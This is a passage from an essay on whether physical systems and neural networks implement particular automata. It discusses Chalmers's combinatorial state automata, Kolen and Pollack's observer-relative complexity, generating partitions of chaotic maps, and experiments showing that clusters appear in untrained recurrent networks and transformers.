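so an input of 0 adds the digit 1 and an input of 1 adds the digit 2. The string 110 now leaves x at 17/27, which is 0.122 in base 3. The string 0110 leaves it at 52/81, or 0.1221. No stored digit is ever 0, so a longer string cannot end at the same value as a shorter one, and every string has its own value of x.

An analyst can now match this system to any automaton with a two-symbol alphabet. To label a value of x, the analyst reads its digits backwards to recover the string, runs the automaton on that string, and uses the state it ends in as the label. When another symbol arrives, x records the longer string, and its new label is the state the automaton reaches after one more step, so the labels update correctly whatever the automaton's rules are.

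The same system therefore matches the parity machine, a machine that counts 1s in threes, and every other two-symbol machine. Unlike the earlier network with four clusters, the storing system never returns to a state it has left, so the analyst never has to give one state two labels.

Chalmers gives the general version. An input memory is a part of a system that enters a different state for every possible sequence of inputs. A system with an input memory and a dial implements every automaton with the same input-output behaviour. The dial accounts for unreached states, as it did for the clock. Sprevak (2012), in *Three Challenges to Chalmers on Computational Implementation*, notes that the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith obtained a similar result in 2009 from even weaker conditions.

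This conclusion is weaker than Putnam's claim that every system runs every automaton, because the system must still behave correctly and keep a record of its inputs. Even so, if two people behave alike, and each carries a video camera to record inputs and a dial in a pocket, they implement the same automata however differently their brains work. A theory that explains minds by the automata they implement would then come close to explaining them by behaviour alone. Godfrey-Smith, in *Online Papers*, describes the general threat as a dilemma for functionalism, the view that mental states are defined by their causal roles. Either a functional description applies trivially to any complex system, or it only describes behaviour.

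A real record eventually runs out of room, and the conditionals then fail for the next input. Chalmers raises this point about a giant lookup table that lists an output for every series of inputs, but he doubts that it helps much, because a human's finite lifetime imposes a similar limit.

### Automata whose states have parts

Chalmers attributes the result to the kind of automaton involved. Each state of a finite-state automaton has no internal structure, so an analyst can assign it to any collection of physical states. In a combinatorial state automaton (CSA), a state is a list of components, [S¹, S², …, Sⁿ], and each component has a rule that gives its next value from the old components and the input. For example, the squares of a Turing machine's tape are components.

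A finite CSA can't compute anything that a finite-state automaton can't, but a physical system has to meet stricter conditions to implement one. Each component must correspond to a separate physical region, and the rules must hold for every combination of component values, including those that would never come up on an ordinary run.

These conditions exclude some systems that only store their inputs. Take a counter that counts 1s up to three and then returns to zero. Its two components, a high digit and a low digit, run through 00, 01, 10 and 11. The low digit flips on every 1, and the high digit flips on a 1 only if the low digit was 1, which is the rule for carrying.

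An analyst might try to imitate the counter with two copies of the storing system, each recording the whole string. The analyst labels the first copy with the low digit of the count and the second with the high digit. Both labels are correct on any normal run.

Suppose the first copy is in the state it has after the string 1, and the second copy is in the state it has after the string 11. Both labels are 1, so the counter is at binary 11, and another 1 should take it to 00. The first copy moves to its state for the string 11, whose label is 0, as it should be. The second copy moves to its state for 111, whose label is 1 when it should be 0. The imitation fails because the two copies don't interact, so the first can't affect the second. Researchers run the same kind of test on a network when they set one variable to its value from one input and a second variable to its value from another.

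The analyst can repair the imitation by making every part record the new input and the contents of all the parts. In Chalmers's example, three parts have contents a, b and c, and after an input I each part contains the string abcI. Each new state could have come from only one combination, so the analyst can always find a correct label. But the records become about three times longer at each step. After 100 steps they are about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times their original length, and the system would soon be larger than the known universe. Storing each record as a single number would not help, because the number would need just as many digits.

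Chalmers thinks that even these impossibly large systems should not count as implementations. One suggestion is to require a uniform causal mechanism behind each transition, instead of a separate one for each of countless cases. Chalmers leaves the details open.

This remedy does not help with the parity machine, which needs only one component, because a CSA with one component is just a finite-state automaton. Chalmers accepts that most systems implement some CSA with two states, and aims only to show that few implement a given complex one. The remedy helps researchers when the proposed algorithm has several variables that affect one another, but a match between a network and a single two-valued variable needs some other kind of support.

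### Sprevak's criticism

Sprevak argues that moving to CSAs does not block the triviality arguments, even for complex machines. Any CSA can be rewritten as a finite-state automaton by encoding the values of its components as a single number. If the values of each component are numbered 1, 2 and so on, the state [1, 2] becomes 2¹ × 3² = 18, and [2, 1] becomes 2² × 3¹ = 12. Every whole number above 1 has a unique prime factorization, so the encoding loses no information. Writing the states as lists therefore makes no difference unless the components are required to correspond to independent parts of the physical system. Chalmers agrees that without some such requirement the extra structure would be lost.

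Sprevak objects that occupying separate regions is neither necessary nor sufficient for parts to be independent. Radio signals at different frequencies can carry different components through the same space. Some early computers stored many bits as pulses travelling through one tube of mercury and told them apart by their timing. Chalmers concedes that virtual memory is a problem for requiring separate regions, because a computer may move a stored value from one place to another during a computation. Neural networks would often fail this requirement too, since one group of units can carry several variables at once.

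To show that separate regions are not enough, Sprevak takes an ordinary physical object and picks out several regions that touch one another. By Putnam's argument, each region implements any automaton under some labelling. The analyst then treats the borders between regions as inputs and outputs, and labels the border states freely too. Each region now counts as receiving information from its neighbours, and the whole object goes through the transitions of any chosen CSA.

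This construction reproduces the transitions of a run, but the definition also requires correct transitions from every other combination of component values. Sprevak says that adding these is "not hard" but doesn't give the construction. The two-part counter suggests that it is hard. If somebody resets the low digit, the region for the high digit must respond differently to the next 1. A freely chosen label for the border cannot produce that response in an object whose regions barely affect each other. An object could meet this requirement if each region recorded the states of all the others, but this would lead to the explosion in size that Chalmers describes. So Sprevak has good objections to defining independence by region, but has not shown that ordinary objects implement complex CSAs under the full definition.

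Brown (2012), in *Combinatorial-state automata and models of computation*, argues that finite CSAs without inputs have trivial implementations much like the ones CSAs were meant to exclude, although Chalmers had expected a CSA's structure to be enough even without inputs. Brown also objects that CSAs are too powerful because they can perform any computation in a single step. Since a component's next value may depend on the entire previous state, a CSA that holds ten bits can produce their parity at once, with no intermediate steps for a researcher to find. Sprevak similarly objects that rewriting a Turing machine as a CSA puts its control unit and the data on its tape into one undivided list, although the difference between them is part of how the machine works. A match with a CSA may therefore reveal little about the algorithm behind a result.

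These criticisms don't refute the basic idea of independent parts. Sprevak thinks the idea is fundamentally correct and may be the start of an answer to the triviality arguments, but calls it a "promissory note" until someone can define independence without relying on what an observer treats as independent. Sprevak prefers to define independence by what the parts represent. Shagrir is more favourable and thinks Chalmers's account of implementation, perhaps with some changes, avoids the worst consequences of Putnam's and Searle's arguments.

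Curtis-Trudel (2024), in *Computation in Context*, lists seven kinds of constraint that philosophers have proposed, from causal and mechanistic ones to naturalness, reports that none has clearly won, and suggests accepting that implementation is relative to a labelling scheme. Gottlob Frege pointed out that a pile of playing cards has no number until somebody says whether to count cards or packs. The answer may be 52 or 1, but nobody concludes that counting is trivial. Similarly, once an analyst has decided to count the 1s in x, it is a fact that the rule x′ = (x + u)/2 matches the parity machine and that x′ = u/2 does not.

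Curtis-Trudel holds that an analyst can have non-arbitrary grounds for choosing a labelling scheme. If the storing system outputs only whether x is at least 1/2, its behaviour gives the analyst grounds for labelling x by the latest bit, but not for labelling it by parity.

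## How moving a boundary changes the machine that is found

The storing system puts each new bit at the front of a binary number. The doubling map does the reverse. It doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops the whole-number part, which shifts the binary digits one place to the left and removes the first. An analyst has to draw a great many boundaries to read parity from the storing system, but in the doubling map, moving a single boundary can change the machine that the analyst finds.

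### One map, several machines

Suppose an observer writes "low" whenever x is below the boundary and "high" otherwise. The map takes no inputs, so the observer wants a machine that produces symbols instead of reading them. Each state has an arrow to a next state for every symbol that can come next. The observer looks for the smallest machine that produces exactly the sequences they could record.

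With the boundary at 1/2, the record is the binary expansion of the starting point, with "low" for 0 and "high" for 1. Every string of binary digits is the expansion of some number, so every sequence of lows and highs can occur, and a machine with one state and two arrows back to itself can produce them all.

With the boundary at 1/4, x is low only if its first two digits are both 0. Suppose x is low and the next value is high. Then x lies between 1/8 and 1/4, the next value lies between 1/4 and 1/2, and the one after that lies between 1/2 and 1, which is high again. The sequence low-high-low therefore never occurs, and the machine has to remember enough to avoid it:

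| State | Next state after "low" | Next state after "high" |
|---|---|---|
| open | after low | open |
| after low | after low | must be high |
| must be high | (cannot occur) | open |

Moving the boundary from 1/2 to 1/4 reduces the number of possible three-symbol sequences from 8 to 7, and the number of ten-symbol sequences from 1,024 to 351. In the long run, each extra symbol multiplies the number of sequences by about 1.755 instead of 2. The logarithm of this factor is the topological entropy, which Shalizi (2009), in *Chaos, Complexity, and Inference*, explains with the question "How many different things can your process do?" It falls from 1 bit per step to about 0.81.

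| Boundaries | Shortest sequences that cannot occur | States | Bits per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | none | 1 | 1 |
| 1/4 | low-high-low | 3 | 0.81 |
| 1/8 | low-high-low, low-high-high-low | 4 | 0.69 |
| 1/3 and 2/3 (regions A, B, C) | AC, BB, CA | 3 | 1 |

Kolen uses the division into thirds as an example of a deterministic system that looks random to an observer. From A the point may go to A or B, from B to A or C, and from C to B or C.

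The difference between the first two rows is even larger if the machine must also give the probability of each symbol. Suppose the starting point is equally likely to be anywhere in the interval. With the boundary at 1/2, low and high each have probability 1/2 at every step, and one state is still enough. With the boundary at 1/4, the chance of a low depends on how many highs have followed the last low. It is 0 after one high, 1/4 after two, 1/6 after three, 1/5 after four and 3/16 after five, and it never repeats. The machine needs a separate state for each run length, so no finite machine can give the correct probabilities.

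Once the analyst has set the boundary, they have little freedom left in choosing the machine. *Computational Mechanics* (Shalizi and Crutchfield, 1999) showed that the smallest machine that predicts a given symbol process as accurately as possible is unique.

### A rotating point that seems to need a stack

Kolen and Pollack (1993), in *Apparent Computational Complexity in Physical Systems*, argue that an observer's choices can change the kind of machine found in a system as well as its number of states. They don't think a change in the number of states is very interesting, because an observer can produce one in any system. A rock, for example, has one state to the naked eye and a huge number at the atomic level. They point out that Putnam and Searle never considered whether the complexity class also depends on the observer.

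Complexity classes here come from the linguist Noam Chomsky's ranking of formal languages, which are sets of strings. A language is regular if a finite-state automaton can recognize which strings belong to it. The set of strings with some number of r's followed by the same number of l's is not regular. An automaton with, say, 50 states must reach the same state after two different numbers of r's, so it cannot distinguish which number of l's should follow. This language is context-free, meaning an automaton can recognize it using a stack, a pile of tokens with only the top one in reach. The automaton adds a token for each r and removes one for each l.

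One stack can't check that a string has equal runs of r's, c's and l's, because the c's use up the tokens on the stack before the first l arrives. Strings like these form a language in the next class of Chomsky's ranking, the context-sensitive languages. To recognize it, a machine needs memory that it can read and rewrite in any order, and that grows in proportion to the length of the string.

Kolen and Pollack's system is a point that moves round a circle at a constant speed, like a white dot on a spinning bicycle wheel. An observer looks at regular intervals and writes r if the dot is in the right half and l if it is in the left half. If the dot moves 0.15 of a turn between looks and starts just inside the right half, the record is

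rrrr lll rrr llll rrr lll

and then repeats. Kolen and Pollack call a run of r's and the run of l's after it a sentence. This rotator has three kinds of sentence, with four r's and three l's, three r's and four l's, or three of each. At any fixed speed there are at most three kinds, and the two runs in a sentence differ in length by at most one, because the dot crosses two equal halves at the same speed.

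Slower dots produce longer runs of the same symbol. Kolen and Pollack pool the sentences of rotators with many different speeds, as a linguist pools the sentences of many speakers to describe English. The pooled language contains n r's followed by n l's for every n, along with sentences in which one run is longer by one, so it is context-free but not regular. They then divide the circle into three regions, r, c and l. Each rotator now has up to seven kinds of sentence, and each sentence in the pooled language consists of three runs whose lengths differ by at most one, which makes the language context-sensitive.

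The dots move exactly as before, so the change of class comes from the observer. Kolen and Pollack conclude that the computational complexity of a physical system "cannot be an intrinsic, objective property". They call this the observers' paradox, which is also the title of the longer 1995 version of their paper.

### One rotator at one speed

This argument depends largely on pooling. The dot that moves 0.15 of a turn has only three kinds of sentence, and any language with a finite number of sentences is regular, because an automaton can list them all. With three regions there are seven kinds of sentence, so that language is regular too. A single rotator at a fixed speed therefore produces a regular language under both divisions. The class changes only for the pooled language, which no single rotator produces.

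An observer could also ignore sentences and count every stretch of the record as a string in the language. The physicists James Crutchfield and Karl Young, whose work Kolen and Pollack are criticizing, do this. If the dot moves an irrational fraction of a turn at each step, its record never repeats exactly, and the language is not context-free. A context-free language that has arbitrarily long strings, and contains every stretch of each of them, must include some block of symbols repeated any number of times in a row. The rotator can't repeat a block indefinitely, because the dot starts each repetition in a slightly different place and eventually crosses a boundary too early or too late. The same reasoning applies to two regions and to three, so adding a third region doesn't change whether the language is context-free.

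Kolen and Pollack object that counting every stretch is a choice that affects the class. They show that, even with the same two regions, the pooled language becomes context-sensitive if the observer cuts the record into sentences of three runs (r's, l's, then r's again). This supports their conclusion, but it also means that moving from two regions to three is not the only cause of the paradox.

Kolen and Pollack answer the complaint about pooling with a single deterministic system in which a chaotic process, smoothed so that it varies slowly, keeps changing the speed of the rotation. When they plotted the length of each run of r's against the length of the run of l's, the points followed a diagonal line. In a regular language, every long enough string has a part that can be repeated any number of times, and the result is still in the language. Such repetition would appear on the plot as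 horizontal or vertical lines, so they took the diagonal as a sign of a context-free language. With three regions, they found a diagonal in three dimensions.

This is a better example, but it works only if the runs have no maximum length. If the speed never falls below some minimum, there are only finitely many possible sentences, and a large enough automaton can list them. No finite record can show whether the runs have a maximum length. Kolen and Pollack deny that the rotator contains a stack, since nothing in it can add and remove symbols at will. The runs balance because the two halves of the circle are equal.

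The class of a language is also a poor guide to how varied a system's behaviour is. *The number of binary rotation words* (Frid and Jamet, 2014) counts the sequences that rotators produce at every speed and for every way of cutting the circle into two arcs. The number of sequences of length n grows only as n⁴, so the topological entropy is zero. The doubling map with its boundary at 1/2 produces all 2ⁿ sequences, but its language belongs to the lowest of Chomsky's classes.

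Other work gives clearer examples of single systems that finite automata cannot describe. A map with one hump, such as x′ = ax(1 − x), settles into cycles of 2, 4, 8 and more steps as a increases, until at a critical value the cycle becomes infinitely long. Crutchfield and Young proved that the smallest machine for such a system at this value has infinitely many states. Moore and Lakdawala (2000), in *Queues, Stacks, and Transcendentality at the Transition to Chaos*, showed that adding one stack to a finite automaton is still not enough, but adding two stacks is, as is adding one queue, a memory that returns items in the order they were stored.

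Lakdawala reports in *The Computational Complexity of Symbolic Dynamics at the Onset of Chaos* that, at the onset of chaos, maps with one hump produce languages in a class between context-free and context-sensitive, while maps with two humps produce context-sensitive languages. The class differs here because the maps differ. Kolen and Pollack are right that a physical system has no complexity class until somebody fixes a way of observing it, but once that is fixed, we can still learn something about the system from its class.

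### Nearby states that move apart

*Fool's Gold* argues that using smaller regions does not avoid these problems in systems with sensitivity to initial conditions. In these systems, nearby states move apart exponentially fast while remaining inside a limited part of the state space.

The doubling map doubles small distances at every step. If an analyst divides the interval into a thousand equal regions, the points in any one region cover the whole interval after ten steps. If the regions are half as wide, this takes eleven steps. Each halving therefore gives the analyst only one more step of useful prediction. For the same reason, no division of the interval into two or more subintervals is a closed partition.

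Kolen demonstrates the same effect in a recurrent network with three state units. The network outputs A when the first unit is below zero and B otherwise. Kolen started it from 1,000 points inside a ball of radius 0.01. After one step the ball had stretched in one direction. At the seventh step the points first lay on both sides of the output boundary, and after seventeen they were spreading along a two-dimensional sheet. After fifty they filled the network's attractor, the part of the state space where its activity stays in the long run.

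The network is deterministic, but an observer who knows only that it started in the ball can't predict whether the output after fifty steps will be A or B. Once the observer divides the state space into regions, the same region sometimes leads to one region and sometimes to another, as if by chance.

The usual extraction procedure would hide this, because it keeps only the most common transition. In the doubling map with a boundary at 1/2, half the visits to the low region are followed by another low visit and half by a high one. If the records contained slightly more low-to-low transitions than low-to-high ones, the procedure would produce a machine that never leaves the low region.

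A more careful analyst would notice the two destinations, but would then have to tell whether the system is random with few states or deterministic with many, which Kolen thinks is very difficult and probably intractable. Crutchfield, in *The Calculi of Emergence*, likewise holds that what an observer finds ordered, random or complex depends on the data, memory and time available. The analyst could switch to a more powerful kind of machine, such as one with a stack, but Kolen uses the rotator to warn that the division into regions may have created the apparent need for it.

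Kolen showed that extraction can fail in this way, but not that it fails in every trained network. The three-unit network has no changing input and no task, and a network that represents parity with two tight clusters of states need not move nearby states further apart. Casey later proved that extraction succeeds at a fine enough resolution when a network robustly models a finite automaton. Kolen's work on networks with random weights raises a separate doubt about what we can infer from clusters.

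### Partitions that the system singles out

According to specialists in dynamical systems, some boundaries are better than others. Boundaries that form a generating partition lose no information, because the full sequence of regions a point visits is in principle enough to identify its exact starting point.

The boundary at 1/2 is generating for the doubling map. The first ten symbols are the first ten binary digits of x, so they locate x to within 1/1,024, and every further symbol halves the uncertainty. The boundary at 1/4 is not generating, because some different points produce the same symbols forever. For example, 0.3 and 0.8 are both high and both move to 0.6, so further symbols can't tell them apart. The boundary at 1/2 separates 0.3 from 0.8, and every other pair of points that move to the same place.

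Bollt, Stanford and colleagues (2000), in *Validity of threshold-crossing analysis of symbolic dynamics from chaotic time series*, studied what happens when an experimenter puts the boundary in the wrong place. Their main example is the tent map, which rises in a straight line from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1/2 and falls back to 0 at x = 1. Points at equal distances on either side of the peak move to the same place, so the boundary has to be at the peak. Bollt and colleagues moved the boundary through 1,024 positions and, at each one, counted the different sequences in a run of about a million steps.

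The topological entropy was highest with the boundary at the peak and fell to zero at the ends of the interval, where only one symbol ever occurs. But it didn't fall steadily. It often stayed level for a stretch, and sometimes it rose again as the boundary moved further from the peak. Bollt and colleagues explain the rises by sequences that disappear and then return. Write a for a point below the boundary and b for a point above it. The sequence abbba behaves like this:

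| Boundary | Does abbba occur? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 3/8 | yes | 0.36, 0.72, 0.56, 0.88, 0.24 |
| 5/16 | no | |
| 1/4 | yes | 0.13, 0.26, 0.52, 0.96, 0.08 |

The two examples follow different paths, and neither path fits the sequence at 5/16. So if an experimenter moves a badly placed boundary a little and the entropy rises, they can't conclude that the new position is closer to the right one. Bollt and colleagues found similar curves for a two-dimensional map and for measurements of a chemical reaction.

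*Contextual Emergence from Physics to Cognitive Neuroscience* (Atmanspacher, 2007) applies the idea to brains. Mental states would correspond to regions in a space of neural states, and the dynamics of the neural states would in principle determine the right regions. Two psychologists' models are compatible if both use generating partitions, but if they choose their regions ad hoc, there will generally be no well-defined mapping between the models. On this view, psychology may lack unity partly because its categories do not follow the dynamics of the brain.

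This is a serious answer to the strongest form of Kolen and Pollack's conclusion, because the difference between a boundary at 1/2 and one at 1/4 in the doubling map is a fact about the map. But it does not single out one machine. The division into thirds is also generating, since no third is wide enough to contain two points that move to the same place. Dividing at 1/2 and dividing into thirds both give the correct entropy of 1 bit per step, but the first leads to a machine with one state and the second to a machine with three. *Estimating good discrete partitions from observed data* (Kennel and Buhl, 2002) notes that very different partitions of the same system may all be satisfactory.

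Some explanations of a network also shouldn't require a generating partition. Suppose a network keeps parity in two clusters, and its exact position inside each cluster varies slightly with earlier inputs. The division into two clusters is closed and explains the network's answers, but it isn't generating, because the sequence of clusters doesn't reveal the exact starting vector. To make it generating, the analyst would have to add boundaries that record details with no effect on the answer. An algorithm is useful as an explanation partly because it leaves such details out, so an interpretability researcher usually has more reason to look for a closed partition that accounts for the output.

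### Searching in more than one dimension

Finding a generating partition is difficult. The rule is simple in one dimension, where the boundaries go at the map's peaks and troughs, the points where it folds the interval over on itself. But in two dimensions the fold is a curve that can be very complicated. For the Hénon map, a standard two-dimensional example, Bollt and colleagues report a conjecture that the correct boundary is a zigzag through infinitely many points where two families of curves touch. Experimenters are tempted to use a straight line instead because it is much easier to draw.

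Li and Lan (2026) write in *The Symbolic Partition of Chaotic Flows Based on Ordinal Patterns* that rigorous existence proofs cover only hyperbolic systems, in which stretching and contracting directions are cleanly separated everywhere. They describe both existence and construction as open problems for other systems and for high-dimensional ones. Existence is easier to prove if the symbols may fail to identify a negligible set of starting points, but such a proof doesn't provide a usable boundary.

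A generating partition achieves the true maximum entropy, but Kennel and Buhl explain why an analyst who has only data goes wrong by trying many partitions and keeping the one with the highest entropy. If the analyst divides the state space into small enough boxes and gives each box a symbol at random, a finite series of measurements hardly ever visits the same box twice. The symbols then look completely random, and the estimated entropy is as high as it can be. The analyst would keep this partition, despite learning nothing about the system from its symbols. It resembles Putnam's labelling of the rock, where a new region for every moment allowed any sequence of labels.

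Kennel and Buhl's own method finds pairs of points with similar symbol sequences, checks whether they are also close in the state space, and adjusts the boundaries to reduce the number of pairs that are far apart. With 2,000 points from a two-dimensional map, they obtained a partition very close to one that other researchers had calculated from the map's equations. The method also gives sensible results on noisy data, for which no partition can be truly generating. But there are many competing solutions, and the search has to cover all of them.

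A trained network's output already divides its states, which gives the analyst a starting partition that a chaotic map lacks. Blair and Pollack (1995), in *Analysis of Dynamical Recognizers*, start from the boundary between the states in which a network accepts a string and those in which it rejects it. If the same symbol sends points in one region to different regions, they split that region accordingly, and they repeat this until no more splits are necessary. If the process ends, the partition is closed and the automaton built from it reproduces the network's answers exactly. If the network's language is not regular, the number of states keeps growing.

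They tried this on networks with two hidden units, each trained on one of seven small languages. A computer has to approximate the state space by a grid, so they compared two grids:

| Network | States found, 200 × 200 grid | States found, 500 × 500 grid | Smallest automaton for the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Task 2 | 341 | 881 | 3 |
| Task 4, after 200 rounds of training | 2,052 | 7,248 | 4 |
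| Task 4, after 400 rounds | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Task 5 | 21 | 7 | 4 |

The network for task 2 classified all its training strings correctly, but it had apparently learned a language that no finite automaton can recognize. An analyst who forced it into a three-state machine would be describing the task instead of the network. In the network for task 4, the change happened in a single round of training that moved the weights by only 0.004. The finer grid gave as many as 2,564 states just before that round and four just after. Since Blair and Pollack used the same procedure each time, the difference must come from the network.

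The evidence is not conclusive. The process always ends on a finite grid, so Blair and Pollack have to judge from how much the number of states grows between two grids. The result for task 5 shows that a coarse grid can give too many states. The method also separates states only by the answers they lead to, so it can't reveal internal differences that never affect an answer. Blair and Pollack do not claim the method is efficient in higher dimensions. Their finer grid has 250,000 points in two dimensions, and a grid with the same spacing in ten dimensions would have about 10²⁷ points.

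## Clusters and automata in untrained networks

The usual method of extracting an automaton from a network starts with clusters in its hidden vectors, which researchers have often attributed to training. An untrained control tests this explanation by applying the same analysis to a network with random weights. Several such controls have produced clusters, and sometimes a correct automaton.

### A random network and the Reber grammar

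The Reber grammar is a small automaton that generates strings of the letters T, P, S, X and V, with B at the start and E at the end. In the late 1980s Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland trained recurrent networks to predict the next letter in these strings, and found that the hidden vectors formed clusters. They had also plotted the hidden vectors of a network before training, and these already clustered by the most recent letter. They still described the clusters as a product of training.

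In *The Origin of Clusters in Recurrent Neural Network State Space*, Kolen (1994) built a network with two hidden units, drew its weights from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and did not train it. After every Reber string of up to eight symbols, the hidden vector fell into one of several tight clusters. A cluster diagram grouped the vectors by the last symbol and then by the symbol before it.

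The last two symbols determine the state of the Reber grammar. For example, an S that follows a T or another S leaves the grammar in its first state, while an S that follows an X leaves it in its fifth. An analyst could therefore label the clumps with the grammar's states and get a correct automaton from a random network. Kolen notes that an output layer could do the same by joining the right clumps with "or". Putnam also joined regions of the rock's state space with "or", but the labels on the network's clumps also work on strings nobody has tried.

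The clumps depend little on the grammar. When Kolen fed the network symbols in random order, its hidden vectors covered much the same parts of the plane as for valid strings. A second kind of random network, in which each symbol also changes the weights that multiply the old state, gave similar results. Kolen concluded that training mostly adjusts how the output layer reads the hidden state, but this is a broad conclusion to draw from a grammar that needs only two symbols of memory.

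### Why maps that shrink distances produce clusters

A map is a contraction if it brings every two points closer together by at least some fixed factor. The storing system x′ = (x + u)/2 is a contraction because each step halves the distance between any two values of x. After an input of 1, x is in the upper half of the interval from 0 to 1, and after a 0 it is in the lower half. The last two bits determine the quarter, with strings ending in 00, 10, 01 and 11 putting x in the four quarters from left to right. The last three bits determine the eighth, and so on.

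Suppose an analyst runs this system on a long random string and uses k-means to find four clusters. The clusters will be close to the four quarters. The next quarter depends only on the present quarter and the new bit, so the partition is closed, and the extraction procedure returns a deterministic machine whose state encodes the last two bits. The labelling isn't contorted and the machine describes the system correctly, but the system did not learn this structure.

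Tiňo, Čerňanský and Beňušková, in *Markovian Architectural Bias of Recurrent Neural Networks*, proved that the same thing happens in larger networks. Let f_s be the map that the network applies when it reads the symbol s, and suppose there is a constant C below 1 such that, for every symbol and every two hidden vectors x and y,

|f_s(x) − f_s(y)| ≤ C |x − y|.

If two strings differ at the start but share their last r symbols, each shared symbol multiplies the distance between their hidden vectors by at most C. With N hidden units, each between 0 and 1, any two hidden vectors are at most √N apart. After the r shared symbols, the distance is therefore at most C^r √N.

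Networks that start with small weights usually satisfy this condition. The logistic function, which squeezes each unit's value into the range from 0 to 1, has a slope of at most 1/4, so the whole map is a contraction unless the weight matrix stretches some distance by a factor of 4 or more. Tiňo and colleagues used 16 units with weights drawn between −0.5 and 0.5. The largest stretch for such weights is typically about 2.3, which makes C about 0.58. Two strings that share their last ten symbols therefore leave the network in states within about 0.02 of each other, in a space whose corners are up to 4 apart.

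A Markov model predicts the next symbol from only the last few symbols, hence the "Markovian" in the title. The phrase "architectural bias" comes from the psychologists Morten Christiansen and Nick Chater, who noticed the same early structure in 1999 but did not explain it.

Tiňo and colleagues then measured how useful the clusters are. They ran a network on a training sequence, divided its hidden vectors into up to 300 clusters with k-means, and counted which symbols followed each cluster. They used these counts in place of the network's output layer. One test sequence came from a chaotic laser whose changes in activity they had sorted into four symbols. The other came from a language of nested pairs, in which every 1 needs a matching 3 and every 2 a matching 4, as in 1243. The scores below measure the average surprise at the next symbol. Lower is better, and guessing uniformly among the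 four symbols scores 1.

| | Laser | Nested pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Markov model with variable memory | 0.20 | 0.62 |
| Clusters from the untrained network | 0.17 | 0.68 |
| Trained network | 0.14 | 0.52 |
| Best possible score | unknown | 0.48 |

Training the network improved on the untrained clusters by only 0.03 on the laser sequence but by 0.16 on the nested pairs. The gain was larger on the nested pairs because a predictor has to keep track of every open pair, and a network that gradually loses information about its early inputs can't do that. A researcher who looked only at the trained networks could have greatly overestimated how much training helped on the laser sequence. Tiňo and colleagues recommend always comparing a trained network with clusters from the untrained one and with Markov models.

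Tiňo and colleagues also disagree with Kolen, who holds that clusters that appear without training are not information-processing states. They argue that the clusters are such states, because each one groups histories that tend to have similar continuations. Both positions fit the data, and they differ mainly over whether a state has to be learned to count as one. In *Architectural Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Tiňo and Hammer (2003) add that the early clusters form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales, and prove bounds on its dimension that depend on the entropy of the input source. The geometry of an untrained network's activations therefore carries information about the process that generates its inputs, which makes it easy to mistake for a learned model of that process.

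### Markovian Circuit Tracing

Abdullah (2026), in *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, made a similar comparison with transformers, using data from hidden Markov models, whose true states the experimenter knows. Such a model moves at random among a few hidden states and emits a visible symbol at each step, with probabilities that depend on its current state.

Abdullah's main model has four states and six symbols. From state 1, for example, it stays in state 1 with probability 0.7, moves to state 2 with probability 0.2 and to state 3 with probability 0.1. Abdullah kept the transition probabilities fixed and varied how much the symbols reveal about the state. State 1 emits its most common symbol 78% of the time in the easy version, 45% in the medium and 24% in the hard.

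For each version, Abdullah trained five small transformers from different random seeds to predict the next symbol. All 15 came within about 0.02 nats (0.03 bits) per symbol of the best possible predictor. Abdullah then followed the usual extraction method, using k-means to group the activations at one fixed point in each network into four clusters. Abdullah matched each cluster to a hidden state using sequences whose states are known, then estimated the transition matrix by counting transitions between clusters in new sequences.

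Abdullah scored the estimate by its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the true matrix, averaged over the four rows. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. An exact match scores 0, and a matrix with 1/4 in every entry, which contains no information about the transitions, would score about 0.37.

| Version | Trained | Untrained | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
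| Easy | 0.114 | 0.120 | 0.379 |
| Medium | 0.221 | 0.271 | 0.355 |
| Hard | 0.360 | 0.350 | 0.367 |

In the easy version, the trained networks score well above the shuffled labels but only about 0.006 above the untrained networks, a difference that chance could easily produce with five seeds (p = 0.32). The untrained networks probably do well because the latest symbol usually identifies the hidden state, and the state usually persists. A random transformer that only passes on information about the latest symbol would then have clusters that follow the hidden states.

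Training makes a clear difference only in the medium version, where it improved the score for all five seeds, by 0.049 on average (p = 0.0086). Even there, the untrained networks scored nearly two thirds of the way from random labels (0.359) to the trained result. In the hard version, the trained networks do no better than random labels, and the untrained ones do only slightly better.

Abdullah also tested whether a linear probe, a simple readout fitted to the activations, could recover the probabilities that an ideal observer would assign to the four hidden states. The probe explained 92.5% of the variance in the easy version and 77.7% in the hard one. But probes on untrained networks did about as well, and probes given only the last four symbols did as well or better. High accuracy from such a probe is therefore not evidence that training built a model of the hidden states.

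### Swapping activations and forcing states

Abdullah used two kinds of intervention to test whether the trained networks use the clusters. In a swap, Abdullah replaced an activation with one from another sequence and measured how much the output changed. If a cluster works as a single state, swapping in an activation from the same cluster should change the output very little. In state forcing, Abdullah replaced the activation at position 12 with the centre of a chosen cluster and measured how far the output was from the symbol probabilities of the matching hidden state.

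| KL divergence | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in output after a swap within a cluster | 0.009 | 0.007 | 0.001 |
| Change in output after a swap between clusters | 0.236 | 0.080 | 0.003 |
| Distance from the target output, nothing forced | 0.785 | 0.385 | 0.039 |
| Distance after forcing the correct cluster | 0.323 | 0.188 | 0.022 |
| Distance after forcing a wrong cluster | 0.938 | 0.394 | 0.023 |

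In the easy and medium versions, the cluster strongly affects the output. In the easy version, swaps between clusters change the output about 27 times as much as swaps within them. In the hard version, forcing a wrong cluster works as well as forcing the correct one, so the improvement over no forcing does not depend on which state the analyst chose.

In the easy version, the transitions between clusters are just as visible without training, but the trained network's output depends on which cluster its activation is in. An untrained network's outputs have no reason to match the symbol probabilities of the hidden states, so training must at least have connected the clusters to the right outputs. This resembles Kolen's suggestion about recurrent networks. A researcher could fairly say that the trained network uses these states, but not that it learned to form them.

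The four clusters are also only an approximate automaton. If they were the states of a first-order Markov chain, the previous cluster would not help predict the next one once the present cluster was known. In the easy version, knowing the present cluster improves the prediction by 0.104 nats, and also knowing the previous one adds another 0.011. The figures for the medium version are 0.032 and 0.005, and in the hard version there is essentially no gain.

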